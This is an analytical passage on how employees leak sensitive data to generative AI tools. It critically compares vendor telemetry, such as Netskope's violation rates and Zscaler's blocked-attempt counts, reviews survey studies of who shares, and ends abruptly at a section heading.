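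Harmonic detected 579,113 instances of sensitive data, of which 98,034 went through free or personal plans. That matches the 16.9% the company states, so its figures are at least internally consistent. *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk* (Watson, 2026) first gives 98,034 as the total number of sensitive instances. A few paragraphs later it correctly gives the total as about 579,000, but calls them prompts. An instance may not be a whole prompt, because one long document can contain a sales forecast, a customer's address and a password.

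Harmonic's rate is also lower because it includes translation and design tools, which received more than a quarter of all the prompts but accounted for only about 2% of the sensitive instances. Without them, the rate would be about 3.5 per 100. For ChatGPT alone it was about 4.2, judging by the shares Watson reports.

The company's own figures vary even more from one publication to the next. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 8.5% of the prompts Harmonic analysed were potentially sensitive. Harmonic's figures for the second quarter of 2025 were 4.37% of prompts and about 22% of uploaded files. Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* put the share of files at 26.4% for the following quarter. Files are more likely than prompts to contain sensitive material because an employee who uploads a spreadsheet sends every row, even those irrelevant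 to the question. The fall from 8.5% to 2.6% may not reflect progress, because the mix of tools and customers changed in the meantime, and the second-quarter sample covered about 300 tools while the full-year dataset covered 665.

Harmonic's figures on Chinese AI tools are an extreme case. In its 2025 dataset, employees sent 925,519 prompts to such tools, with 0.7 sensitive instances per 100 prompts. Harmonic Security's *All Organizations Now Have Employees Using China-Based AI Tools* (2026) covers 79 organisations in the first half of 2026 and counts only 26,530 prompts and 1,510 files. Its categories of sensitive data add up to about 17,100 instances, or 61 per 100 submissions. The method or the sample must have changed, because employees are very unlikely to have become almost 90 times more careless in a few months while nearly abandoning the tools. Harmonic nevertheless presents the new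 figures as a rise, by comparing 535 incidents of sensitive exposure in an older study with all 26,530 prompts in the new one.

Comparisons within a single dataset are safer because the software's errors are similar on both sides. The two browser datasets agree closely on ChatGPT's share, for example. ChatGPT accounted for 71% of the sensitive instances in Harmonic's 2025 data, and LayerX's figures imply that it accounted for about 70% of sensitive conversations.

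### Netskope's falling rate

Netskope reports how use and violations changed between October 2024 and October 2025. Prompts at a typical organisation rose from 3,000 a month to 18,000. Violations of data policy, which Netskope describes as users sending sensitive data to AI apps, doubled to 223 a month, so there must have been about 112 a year earlier. Dividing violations by prompts gives a different picture from the doubling:

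- A year earlier: 112 ÷ 3,000, or about 3.7 violations per 100 prompts
- At the end of the period: 223 ÷ 18,000, or about 1.2 violations per 100 prompts

The number of recorded violations doubled while the rate fell by two-thirds.

Netskope attributes the gap to weak detection. It says half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policies for AI apps, so their employees may be sending sensitive data that nobody records. The true number of violations is therefore probably higher than the recorded number. But weak detection alone doesn't explain a falling rate, because organisations without such policies would have missed violations in 2024 too. It could explain the fall only if the extra prompts came mostly from organisations or tools that the rules don't cover. That could have happened, since new AI features often arrive before anyone writes a rule for them.

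The number of people who broke the rules doubled while the number of AI users tripled, so the share of users with a violation fell by about a third, to 3%. Employees may have become more careful, but the share could also have fallen without anyone changing their habits. If new users mostly ask for recipes and help with emails, few of them will break a rule. Employers also moved many people to company accounts during the year, and pasting a contract into an approved account may be allowed where pasting it into a personal one is not.

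Netskope could distinguish between these explanations by following the same organisations under the same rules for a year and checking a random sample of prompts by hand. It has not published such a test.

The calculation also assumes that the two monthly figures describe the same kind of organisation. Netskope calls 223 an average in its text, but its charts show medians (the value for the organisation in the middle), and other numbers in the text suggest that the charts are right. The quarter of organisations with the most violations have about 2,100 a month, so the mean would be about 525 even if all the others had none. The median can be much lower. The figure of 18,000 prompts must similarly be a median, because the top 1% of organisations each send more than 1.4 million prompts a month.

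If half of organisations have no rules that could detect a violation, the median organisation should record few or none. The figure of 223 therefore probably covers only organisations that have such rules, while the 18,000 may cover all of Netskope's customers. If so, the rates of 3.7 and 1.2 are too rough to quote as measurements, although the fall is probably too large to be caused by mixing the two groups.

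If the organisations with the most violations are also the ones that send the most prompts, at more than 70,000 a month, they record up to three violations per 100 prompts, more than twice the typical rate. Their staff may be less careful, or their rules may be stricter. An employer that starts checking for source code as well as card numbers will record more violations even if its staff behave no differently.

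### Zscaler's 410 million violations

Zscaler published the largest count, with 410,181,006 violations involving ChatGPT, 242,263,311 involving Codeium and 31,223,009 involving GitHub Copilot in the last seven months of 2025. Harmonic's data implies about 412,000 sensitive instances in ChatGPT during the whole year, roughly a thousand times fewer. Both companies may have counted accurately. An employer can't use either total to estimate how likely its staff are to submit something sensitive without knowing how many employees and prompts the total covers.

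Zscaler defines a violation as an attempt to send sensitive information to an AI application that a policy blocks. By that definition, the 410 million violations were all stopped before the information leaked. The count shows that people or programs often try to send restricted material and that the rules catch at least some of it, but it doesn't measure how much got through.

Zscaler notes that AI features inside other software often send content automatically, so many of the attempts may not have been a person's decision. For example, a coding assistant can resend the surrounding code each time a developer asks for a suggestion, so a single password in a file could trigger the same rule many times in an afternoon. Zscaler does not report how many different people or documents were involved in the violations it recorded.

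Dividing the number of violations by Zscaler's count of AI "transactions", 989 billion in 2025, does not solve the problem. These transactions appear to be web requests rather than prompts, because Grammarly, which checks text as people write it, produced 327 billion of them, against 120 billion for ChatGPT. Grammarly had fewer than 842,000 violations, which placed it below all ten applications on Zscaler's list. That count may be a poor guide to what people write in Grammarly, since organisations blocked more than half of its transactions outright, leaving people fewer chances to break the rules on what they may enter.

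Zscaler's older figures don't fit its new ones. Claremont Graduate University's *New Release* (2025) summarised a Zscaler report that found 4.2 million data violations across AI applications in 2024. Zscaler now says that ChatGPT violations rose by 99.3% in a year, which would put the earlier total for ChatGPT alone at more than 200 million. The two reports must have used different samples or definitions. The university also wrote that 1.3 million US social security numbers "leaked" to AI tools, although it described the underlying incidents as blocked.

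### Code, contracts and personal data

The companies also disagree about what people submit. Netskope found that source code made up 42% of violations, regulated data such as health and financial records 32%, and intellectual property 16%. In Harmonic Security's data, code made up 26.5% of the sensitive instances. Press accounts give either that figure or 30.3%, which includes a separate category for proprietary source code. Legal text and material on mergers and settlements made up another 38.5%, and financial forecasts, investment data and sales prospects 16.6%.

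LayerX reports very different results. Personal data appeared in 5.81% of all conversations, or about 90% of the sensitive ones. Financial data and IT security data each appeared in just under 1%. LayerX doesn't report a category for source code or legal documents, so a secret algorithm pasted in by an engineer may not be counted, even though an office worker's email with a colleague's name and phone number may well be. Rankings of the most commonly leaked kinds of data therefore depend partly on what the software is set up to detect.

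Cyberhaven's breakdown covers the data that employees put into AI tools, apparently whether or not a customer had marked it as sensitive. The largest category, at 34.2%, was "other". Sales material made up 14.5%, research 10.7% and code only 8.3%. These shares are not directly comparable with Netskope's or Harmonic's, because they measure different things.

Passwords and access keys are rarer but more immediately dangerous, because a stranger can use a working key without understanding the rest of the chat. Harmonic found 5,903 of them, about 1% of its sensitive instances. Coding tools received 0.4% of the prompts but 5.7% of the passwords and keys, probably because developers sometimes store keys in the code they are asking about.

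### How much goes through personal accounts

| Company | What the percentage is a share of | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| LayerX | All AI conversations | 47.1% |
| LayerX | ChatGPT conversations | 61.9% |
| Cyberhaven | ChatGPT usage | 32.3% |
| Netskope | AI users who use a personal app at all | 47% |
| Harmonic Security | Instances of sensitive data | 16.9% |

LayerX and Netskope both report 47%, but the match is a coincidence. LayerX counted conversations, while Netskope counted people, including the 9% of users who switch between personal and company accounts. Someone who asks a personal chatbot one question a month and a company chatbot 50 questions a day counts in full towards Netskope's figure but hardly affects LayerX's.

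Cyberhaven's figure for ChatGPT is about half of LayerX's, although the two companies nearly agree on Claude (58% and 61%). Cyberhaven's customers may be more likely to have bought company accounts for ChatGPT. The summary of Cyberhaven's report states that a third of employees use personal accounts, but the body gives shares of usage, not of employees, for four tools, from 25% for Gemini to 61% for Perplexity.

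LayerX's report confirms what the chart in Akamai's version showed about work email addresses on personal subscriptions, which account for about 7.6% of all conversations. Together with the 47.1%, this means about 55% of the workplace AI conversations in LayerX's data were not covered by a company licence.

Harmonic Security's 16.9% is lower mainly because it describes sensitive data rather than all use. It may also be too low, because Harmonic tracks the type of plan for only five providers but divides by the sensitive instances in all 665 tools. A contract pasted into a free DeepSeek account counts towards the total but not towards the personal share. Harmonic's customers evidently have some visibility of the material in personal accounts, since Harmonic could count 98,034 instances. Its statement that employers have "zero visibility" fits those without monitoring software, and it also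 fits what happens to the text after an employee sends it.

Employees also use personal accounts for private matters. Harmonic Security's *Employees Use Their Personal AI Accounts for Work 64% of the Time* analysed 1.9 million minutes of AI use over seven weeks ending in April 2026, and used a language model to classify each conversation as business, personal or ambiguous. Business made up 64.5% of activity on personal and free accounts. The title could be misread to mean that 64% of AI work happens on personal accounts. The rest of the activity on these accounts was personal or ambiguous, and some of it could still have set off a detector. For example, an employee who asks a chatbot about their mortgage on a work laptop submits their own financial data rather than their employer's.

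### Sensitive material in company accounts

Less than half of the sensitive data in Harmonic Security's records went through accounts that it identified as free or personal. In the second quarter of 2025, Harmonic found that 47.8% of sensitive prompts and files went through ChatGPT Enterprise and 26.3% through the free version of ChatGPT. It counts all of them as exposures, but many were probably ordinary authorised work. A company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise for its legal department presumably expects lawyers to put contracts into it.

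Some of these submissions could still be leaks. A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into the firm's account leaks it if the client has forbidden the use of AI, or if the law requires the data to stay in a country and the provider stores it elsewhere. A banker working on a secret takeover may leak the plan within the bank if administrators outside the deal team can read the chat. The employer may also have approved the account only for public information, as DHS did with commercial AI tools before 2025. Software that records the kind of data and account can't be used to identify these leaks unless someone has also given it the terms of the contract or the list of people on the deal.

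The number of leaks therefore can't be reliably measured from the telemetry. The 16.9% on free and personal plans is the part of Harmonic's data most likely to be leaks, but it includes some private business and perhaps some submissions that the software stopped. Harmonic's chief executive told SiliconANGLE that organisations had responded to most of the sensitive prompts in the earlier study by blocking the request or warning the user. The other 83% is mostly material in accounts that an employer may well have approved, but it also includes an unknown number of leaks.

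LayerX found sensitive data in 3.65% of conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people mostly use through work accounts, and in 8.38% of those with ChatGPT. LayerX suggests the rate is lower for Copilot because business tools operate in a more controlled environment. Another possible reason is that Copilot can already search an employee's work files, so employees have less need to paste anything in. The material would then still reach the model, but a count of prompts might miss it. LayerX does not compare work and personal accounts on the same tool, which would better test whether people are more careful on one than the other.

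### Heavy users, engineers and lawyers

A small share of users accounts for much of the use. In LayerX's data, the median user had 12 conversations with AI tools, the average was 36, and the top 5% had at least 144 each. The top 5% therefore had at least a fifth of all conversations, and the less active half had at most a sixth.

Akamai writes that these heavy users are also more likely to submit sensitive data. That would be true even if they were as careful as everyone else, because they have more conversations. At the overall rate of 6.48%, someone with 144 conversations would have about nine sensitive ones, and someone with 12 would probably have one or none. Neither Akamai nor LayerX reports whether a heavy user's typical conversation is more sensitive than a casual user's. Either way, an employer that wants to reduce sensitive submissions has reason to start with the heavy users, but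 it should not assume that they are reckless, since they may know the rules well.

Cyberhaven found that more than 60% of engineering employees used AI tools, nearly 20 percentage points more than in marketing, the next highest department. About half of all developers were using coding assistants by the end of 2025, up from 20% at the start of the year.

Zscaler attributes 48.9% of AI transactions to engineering and 31.8% to IT, but it assigned each application to the department that uses it most rather than recording who used it. An accountant who writes a macro with Codeium would therefore count as an engineer. Grammarly produced 39% of all transactions, yet the departments other than engineering and IT account for only 19% combined, so Zscaler either left Grammarly out of this analysis or assigned it to one of the two technical departments.

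Legal and governance staff account for 19.5% of the time spent on AI in Harmonic Security's 2026 data, the largest share of any group. The study covered six general chatbots but no dedicated coding assistants, so it leaves out much of engineers' AI use. It also measured use in minutes, and reading through a contract takes longer than asking for a line of code. Legal staff did 81% of their AI work on company plans, compared with 39% for sales and marketing and 18% for operations. Harmonic's release gives no figure for how much of this use involved sensitive material, but it suggests that the people who handle the most confidential documents are not necessarily the ones who put them in the wrong account. Employers may have given legal staff better tools, or legal staff may take more care.

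None of the five companies has published a breakdown by job rank, so their published data can't confirm or refute the surveys in which executives admit to more unapproved use than their staff. An employer should be able to make the comparison by matching its monitoring records to its staff directory. But it might be reluctant to publish the result, and a company that sells to executives might not want to ask for it.

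### What is known about harm

These records cover only what happens until the text reaches the AI tool or a rule blocks it. None of the five companies reports how many of the submissions it counted led to misuse, a fine or a lost client.

People often cite IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* for the cost of harm. The Ponemon Institute did the research, interviewing people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach and estimating what each breach cost in detection, notification, response and lost business. The average was $4.44 million. One organisation in five reported a breach involving shadow AI, and breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none.

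Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the study can't show how often a pasted document leads to one. The $670,000 is a difference between two groups of organisations, which may differ in other ways. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to notice an intruder, and a slow response raises the cost of any breach. A breach involving shadow AI may not have started with an employee pasting in a document, since attackers can also break in through an unapproved tool.

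The figure is not the cost of a single leak, though it is sometimes treated that way. If it were, Netskope's 223 monthly violations would cost a typical organisation almost $150 million a month.

Access keys offer a more direct way to study harm. When an employee pastes a working key into a chatbot, the employer can usually check the logs of the system it opens to see whether anyone else has since used the key. A company that did this for a few thousand keys like those in Harmonic's data could estimate how often such leaks lead to misuse. None of the five has published such a check.

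## Which factors predict leaks, and why knowledge and rank do not prevent them

No published dataset links the text individual workers pasted to a confirmed leak. Identifying who is likely to leak therefore requires combining monitoring records, surveys and a few incidents, even though these sources cover different things. This table ranks eight possible predictors by the strength of that evidence.

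| Factor | What the evidence suggests | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of AI use | Heavier users make more sensitive submissions in total | Telemetry | Strong for the total, unknown for the rate per prompt |
| Account type | The same text is more likely to be a leak in a personal account | Providers' terms, telemetry, incidents | Strong, partly by definition |
| Quality of the approved tool | People turn to personal tools that are easier or save time | Self-report, interviews | Moderate |
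| Department | Legal staff keep to company accounts far more than sales or operations staff | Telemetry | Moderate for choice of account, weak for leaks |
| Rank | Executives admit to more unapproved use than their staff | Self-report, one incident | Moderate for unapproved use, weak for leaks |
| Age | Younger workers admit to more secret sharing | Self-report | Weak |
| Security knowledge | Experts submit sensitive material too | Self-report | Weak on whether they do so more or less than others |
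| Training | Trained workers report more unapproved use | Self-report | Weak, with no evidence that training is the cause |

Amount of use comes first largely because more prompts mean more chances to include a client's name, however careful someone is.

The self-reports in the lower half of the table probably understate how much people use AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of how office workers learn to use AI, cites research in which people reported up to 40% less use for themselves than for others. Some of that gap could come from people overestimating their colleagues' use.

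### Accounts, tools, departments and age

Employees do not seem to save their personal accounts for trivial jobs. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) reported a nearly identical mix of tasks on free and paid accounts, whichever tool people used. The material may still differ, since summarising a public report and summarising a draft contract count as the same kind of task.

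The research firm Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. According to Dynamic Business' *Turns out employees do not trust the AI tools their companies picked*, 88% of employees who had company AI also used personal AI tools for work, often to save time. Those who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only company tools.

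Some employees evidently keep using personal AI tools even when they have an approved one. It is less clear whether the personal tools saved the extra time, because people who use both kinds probably use AI for more of their work and would report bigger savings even if the tools were equally good. Dynamic Business also says employees are putting client information and financial data into personal tools, but it gives no figure for this.

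Convenience seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the answers. Wright (2025), in *Shadow AI*, reported that the most common reason people gave in UpGuard's survey for using unapproved tools was that they were easier. According to TechRadar, Harmonic blames the use of personal tools on awkward logins for company AI, whereas a personal tool often needs little more than a Google account.

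*Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 340 full-time employees, found that inadequate company AI was associated with more frustration but less fear of missing out. The two feelings were related to unapproved use in different ways. Employees may worry less about falling behind when nobody around them is getting ahead. If both feelings push people towards outside tools, an employer that improves its own tools could remove the frustration but increase the fear of missing out.

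Use of company AI plans differs widely between departments. In Harmonic's data, legal staff do about twice as large a share of their AI work on company plans as sales and marketing staff. *Companies struggle to track employees' use of AI tools at work*, an article on the same data, adds that sales and marketing staff account for 17.5% of all AI working hours. Sales and marketing staff therefore spent almost three times as many hours outside company plans as legal staff, about 10.7% of all AI hours compared with 3.7%. But an hour of legal work may well contain more secrets.

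Younger workers are somewhat more likely to admit to sharing sensitive work information with AI. In CybSafe's 2024 survey, 46% of Generation Z and 43% of millennials had done so without their employer's knowledge, compared with 38% of employees overall, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over a Third of Employees Secretly Sharing Work Info with AI*. The gap could reflect how often each generation uses AI.

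Very few sources measure what security experts submit to AI tools. HRTech Edge's *Cisco Report* describes a 2025 Cisco study in which 46% of privacy and security professionals admitted entering employee data into generative AI tools. Knowing the risks did not stop them, though some may have used a company account that allowed it. The published figure also has no comparison group of workers from other fields.

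### Academic studies of who shares

Academic researchers have begun to test several factors at once, which shows whether each one still matters after accounting for the others. Their samples are small, and most of the studies measure use or willingness rather than leaks.

Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. They ran the survey around the start of 2024, when company versions of ChatGPT were new, and did not record which version people used. Each participant judged eleven true-or-false statements about how ChatGPT stores and processes data. The average score was 36%, with "unsure" counted as wrong.

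The test was strict enough to mark 84% of participants wrong for assuming that OpenAI secures the channels people use to communicate with it. ChatGPT does encrypt text on its way to the provider, but the privacy policy did not explicitly promise secure channels. It is more worrying that 90% wrongly believed OpenAI would anonymise their personal information, because someone who believes that has less reason to remove a client's name.

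People whose employer had an AI policy scored slightly better (β = 0.15), but having a policy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. They also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks (β = 0.23). The coefficient β is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

Across the whole sample, knowing more about ChatGPT had no significant effect on how people used it. Among the 121 participants who had no policy or knew of none, those who knew more about ChatGPT used it more often (β = 0.20). They may have been more careful about what they entered, but Nirschl and colleagues did not ask. People with stronger privacy concerns used ChatGPT less often (β = −0.14), but this effect disappeared among those with a policy. Participants aged 45 and over also used it less often, which supports the idea that age differences in sharing come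 partly from differences in use.

A second study, *Far Enough to Share* (Frank, Tharwat and Pocher, 2025), comes closer to measuring leaks. Its 198 participants, who all used AI at least weekly, read a story about Alex, an employee with a deadline and a task involving sensitive data. His company requires him to anonymise the data before using ChatGPT, but this would take too long, so he pastes it in without doing so. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would do the same.

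Each participant read one of eight versions, in which a possible security incident was near or distant in one of four ways. These are the coefficients for willingness to copy Alex:

| Kind of distance | Near version | Distant version |
|---|---|---|
| Social (how close the people involved are) | 0.305 (significant) | 0.156 |
| Spatial (how far away it is) | 0.214 | 0.319 (significant) |
| Temporal (how far in the future it is) | 0.224 | 0.446 (significant) |
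| Hypothetical (how unlikely it is) | 0.136 | 0.414 (significant) |

Frank and colleagues conclude that people share more when harm seems far off or unlikely. General privacy concerns, the perceived benefits of ChatGPT, age, work experience and weekly AI use did not significantly predict sharing. The study excluded people who rarely used AI, so it does not rule out an effect of heavy use.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers published separate tests of each version, not a test of the difference between near and distant. Each version had about 25 participants, although the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 31. They also excluded 63 people who found the story unrealistic, some of whom may have thought so because they would never act like Alex.

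The one story printed in full is labelled "Hypothetical Distance", which should mean that harm is unlikely, but participants read that there was "a high likelihood" of a privacy risk if the data were compromised. A labelling error only in the appendix would not affect the result, but if the researchers mixed up the two versions in their analysis, that part of the result is reversed.

Different kinds of knowledge may have opposite effects. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people who knew more about AI were more willing to tell a health chatbot about themselves (b = 0.10), as were those who used chatbots more often for health information (b = 0.11). People who were better at finding and judging health information online were less willing (b = −0.07). All three effects were much smaller than the effect of perceived benefits (b = 0.38). However, participants were deciding whether to share their own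 information, and people may treat an employer's or a client's information differently.

Researchers in this field have proposed more explanations than they have tested. Xu and Li (2025), in *Why Do Employees Disclose Sensitive Data to GenAI?*, propose that personal motives, the workplace and the technology jointly explain disclosure, but they do not test this framework. *Digital Shadow AI Risk Theoretical Framework (DART)* (2026), a master's thesis, tested a model on two surveys with 374 and 179 usable responses and found support for seven of its eight hypotheses. Support for that many hypotheses does little to show which factor an employer should worry about most.

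### The choice behind one paste

An employee with a deadline has to choose between pasting a document into the wrong account and doing the job in a permitted way. Pasting saves time now. Any trouble would come later, probably never, and would mostly hurt other people. The employee has a selfish reason to paste if

B > p × d × C

where:

- B is what the saved time is worth to the employee, compared with the best permitted alternative
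- p is the chance, as the employee sees it, that the paste will get them into trouble
- d is a number below one that shrinks a cost because it lies in the future
- C is what that trouble would cost the employee personally

The inequality does not include the harm to clients, colleagues and the employer. A conscientious employee would add some of that harm to C, and most people presumably do.

The numbers below are invented. Each person would save 30 minutes, valued at $30 an hour for the junior worker, $80 for the security expert and $200 for the executive. The delay factor is 0.8 for all three.

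| Person | B | p | C | p × d × C | Pastes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior worker | $15 | 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | $24 | No |
| Security expert | $40 | 1 in 4,000 | $100,000 | $20 | Yes |
| Executive | $100 | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $40 | Yes |

The security expert has the most to lose but pastes because they believe the risk is low. If they used the junior worker's estimate of 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would be $80 and they would not paste. The executive pastes mainly because their time is worth so much, and would still paste if getting caught cost $100,000. An approved tool that took only ten minutes longer than the forbidden one would stop both of them, since B would fall to about $13 for the expert and $33 for the executive.

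Suppose that trouble costs everyone involved a total of $500,000. If the chance of trouble is 1 in 1,000, each paste causes an average of $500 in harm, far more than the value of the time it saves any of the three. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the average harm is $5, and even the junior worker's paste would be worthwhile overall. Nobody has measured the chance, so an employer cannot tell how much inconvenience is worth imposing to prevent a paste.

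People do sometimes weigh security in roughly this way. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) gave participants a simulated bank account, told them the risk that someone would break into it, and let them protect it with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. The researchers valued the extra time at each person's estimated wage and found that more than half made the choice that was best for them financially. An employee with a contract to summarise is not told the risk, so a wrong guess about p can easily determine what they do.

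### Why people ignore security rules

Security researchers studied this trade-off long before chatbots. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both experienced and expected. The researchers argue that people comply only up to a certain point, after which their compliance falls. An employer should therefore use this limited "budget" for the rules that matter most.

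On this view, an employee who has already changed a password and sat through a security course may balk at removing 40 names from a spreadsheet, even though removing the names would protect clients more than either earlier task. The idea explains how a well-informed person can break a sensible rule. But it is based on 17 interviews, which makes it closer to a useful metaphor than to a measured quantity, and it does not predict whether experts have larger budgets than other people or just face more demands.

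Later survey data fits this idea. Dobrontei (2026), in *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025*, reported that the share of people who were so overwhelmed by security information that they did nothing rose from 34% to 43% in three years. Awareness of multi-factor authentication rose from 52% in 2021 to 77%, but regular use fell from 94% in 2022 to 53% in 2025.

CybSafe presents this as a widening gap between knowledge and action. If the usage figures cover only people who had heard of the technology, regular users went from about 49% of everyone to about 41%, a much smaller drop than the reported one. Much of the reported fall could then come from people who learned about the technology later, who may have been less keen than the early adopters.

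Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ignoring security advice is often rational. Following the advice takes effort from every user every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. In one of his examples, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Even advice that prevented every such attack would take more time than it saved if each user spent more than about one second a day following it.

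The same calculation can be done for a company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule requiring staff to anonymise text takes each of 1,000 employees five minutes a day, 220 days a year. That is about 18,300 hours a year, or $920,000 at $50 an hour, so the rule pays for itself only if it prevents more than that much harm each year.

Herley was writing about people protecting their own bank accounts, and banks generally refunded them when the advice failed. Leaks to chatbots usually put someone else's interests at risk. The family in the Victorian child protection case gained nothing from the time the worker saved. Pasting material into a chatbot can therefore be rational for the person who does it but harmful overall, whereas Herley argued that the advice itself often did more harm than good overall. He also complained about the lack of data on how often attacks happen and how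 much damage they do, and the same data are lacking for leaks.

Neither theory deals with guilt. People who consider themselves honest usually need a reason why a rule did not apply this time. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called such reasons techniques of neutralisation when they studied young offenders in the 1950s. Someone might deny that anybody was hurt, blame circumstances, or appeal to a higher loyalty. Some leaders in the Australian infrastructure interviews denied harm in this way, taking comfort that an upload contained no customer data.

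Loyalty to the employer is a particularly easy excuse, because the work does get done faster. Huang's (2026) research proposal, *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage*, treats unapproved AI use as "unethical pro-organizational behavior", meaning rule-breaking that people see as helping their employer. If this is right, the most committed employees might be among those most tempted, though the proposal does not yet show that they are.

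Interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), show more clearly how people reason. Some used AI secretly under total bans because they did not want to give up the productivity it gave them, and one wondered about using it behind the scenes to keep the job. Another described how many buttons it takes to read a colleague's chat message while people are waiting in a meeting. For these workers B is unusually large, and some of their reasons are hard to dismiss as excuses. The interviews concern secret use, but they do not establish that anyone leaked sensitive material.

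### Confidence, exceptions and enforcement

Wright reports that the 40% of employees in UpGuard's survey who had AI training were the most likely to use unapproved tools. UpGuard had expected people to use these tools because they did not understand the risks. It instead attributed the results to overconfidence, concluding that people who know more about the risks trust their own judgement more, even against company policy.

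The overconfidence explanation predates generative AI. An article that draws on UpGuard's data, republished on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, cites a McAfee report from about a decade ago in which IT professionals were the worst offenders for using unapproved software. The McAfee report suggested overconfidence as the likely cause.

A correlation between training and unapproved use does not show overconfidence, because a confident person may be right. A security specialist who knows that a particular account keeps no data for training has good reason to estimate a lower risk than a colleague who has only heard about the leaks at Samsung. To show overconfidence, researchers would have to compare confidence with accuracy, which none of these studies did. For example, they could ask specialists to sort 50 documents into those they may and may not paste and to rate their confidence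 in each answer. The researchers could then check the answers against the employer's rules.

Executives may also paste because fewer people can stop or punish them. CISA's acting head had permission to use ChatGPT while the department blocked it for most employees. Someone with less authority might not have got that exception, or thought to ask for it. In the inequality, rank can raise B, because an executive's time is expensive, and lower p, the chance of trouble.

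Weak enforcement also occurs below the top of an organisation. One of the blind and low-vision professionals, to whom other employees occasionally reported, had "turned a blind eye" to forbidden AI use a few times when people seemed to use it responsibly. High rank can also bring more serious consequences. A senator sent eight questions to CISA's acting head, but probably would not have sent them to a junior contracting officer who had uploaded the same documents. No published figures compare how often employers discipline executives and junior staff for the same leak.

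Executives may also fear for their reputations. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, a study of consultants and other professional-service employees in Türkiye, found that anxiety about disclosing AI use and fear of looking incompetent were the factors most strongly associated with hiding it. The adequacy of official tools and the clarity of policies were also factors. The study treats hiding AI use and using it often as separate behaviours. Neither is a leak, but a consultant who wants to hide AI use has a reason to avoid accounts their employer can inspect.

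### Messaging apps at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has had a similar problem with messaging apps. In March 2025 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the DoD's inspector general to examine the defence secretary's reported use of the encrypted app Signal for official business. One of the two reports that followed, the inspector general's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviewed seven earlier reports on how staff handled sensitive information.

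The department prohibits staff from sending nonpublic information through apps it does not control, even if the apps seem secure or are more convenient. Its leaders repeated the rules in several memos between 2016 and 2023, but staff kept breaking them. Early in the pandemic, some people working from home used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops because parts of the department were not ready for remote work, which left them without a good permitted alternative. Others used outside apps because the apps seemed secure and they believed the risk was low.

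The rules on exceptions were also confusing. A 2023 memo required final approval from the chief information security officer, but the March 2025 version of the policy left out that process and did not make clear that the head of a component could not give final approval. The office of the department's chief information officer acknowledged the confusion. Twenty-two of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports were still open in September 2025.

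The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended special training, with a test, for political appointees, generals, admirals and senior civilian executives, but it did not show that these officials broke the rules more often than their subordinates. Nobody had counted how many staff used such apps. The inspector general recommended a department-wide assessment, but the office responsible for intelligence and security agreed only to a smaller one. The case shows that repeating a rule to experienced people who handle secrets for a living does not guarantee that they follow it.

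### Do heavy users explain the link with training?

Trained people may report more unapproved use because heavy AI users get more training. Heavy use also creates more opportunities for leaks, so training and leaks would rise together even if training had no effect on leaks or reduced them.

An employee who is more careful with each prompt can still leak more in total by sending more prompts. In a hypothetical example, one employee sends 100 prompts a month, and 1% of them leak something sensitive. Another sends 20, and 3% of them do. The first leaks once a month on average and the second 0.6 times.

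The same effect can make useful training look harmful. Suppose an untrained person leaks something in 2% of prompts and training halves this. A company has 100 heavy users, who each send 100 prompts a month, and 100 light users, who each send 20. It has trained 80 of the heavy users and 20 of the light ones.

| Invented company | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80 people, 1 leak each | 20 people, 2 leaks each |
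| Light users | 20 people, 0.2 leaks each | 80 people, 0.4 leaks each |
| Total leaks a month | 84 | 72 |

Each column contains 100 people, and the trained group leaks more, even though training halved the leaks of everyone who received it. A survey that compared the two groups would therefore make training appear to backfire.

There is little data on whether heavy users get more training. In *Exploring the use and perceived impact of artificial intelligence in medical internship*, a survey of 307 junior doctors in Palestine, 70% of those with formal AI training used AI daily, compared with 42% of the rest. But only about ten of the doctors (3.3%) had any training, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nirschl and colleagues found a wider range of uses at organisations with AI policies, which fits the same pattern because an employer whose staff already use AI for many tasks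 has more reason to write a policy.

A better comparison of trained and untrained staff would account for their enthusiasm for AI. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of AI use among practising nurses, separates untrained nurses who want training from those who do not. Comparing trained staff with untrained colleagues who want the same training would remove some of the difference in enthusiasm between the groups. Researchers studying leaks could use this design and also record how many prompts each person sends.

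Given the rival explanation, UpGuard's correlation does not show whether training works. That explanation could also account for part of the gap between executives and junior staff, since executives seem to use AI more.

### Which claims about expertise and rank hold up

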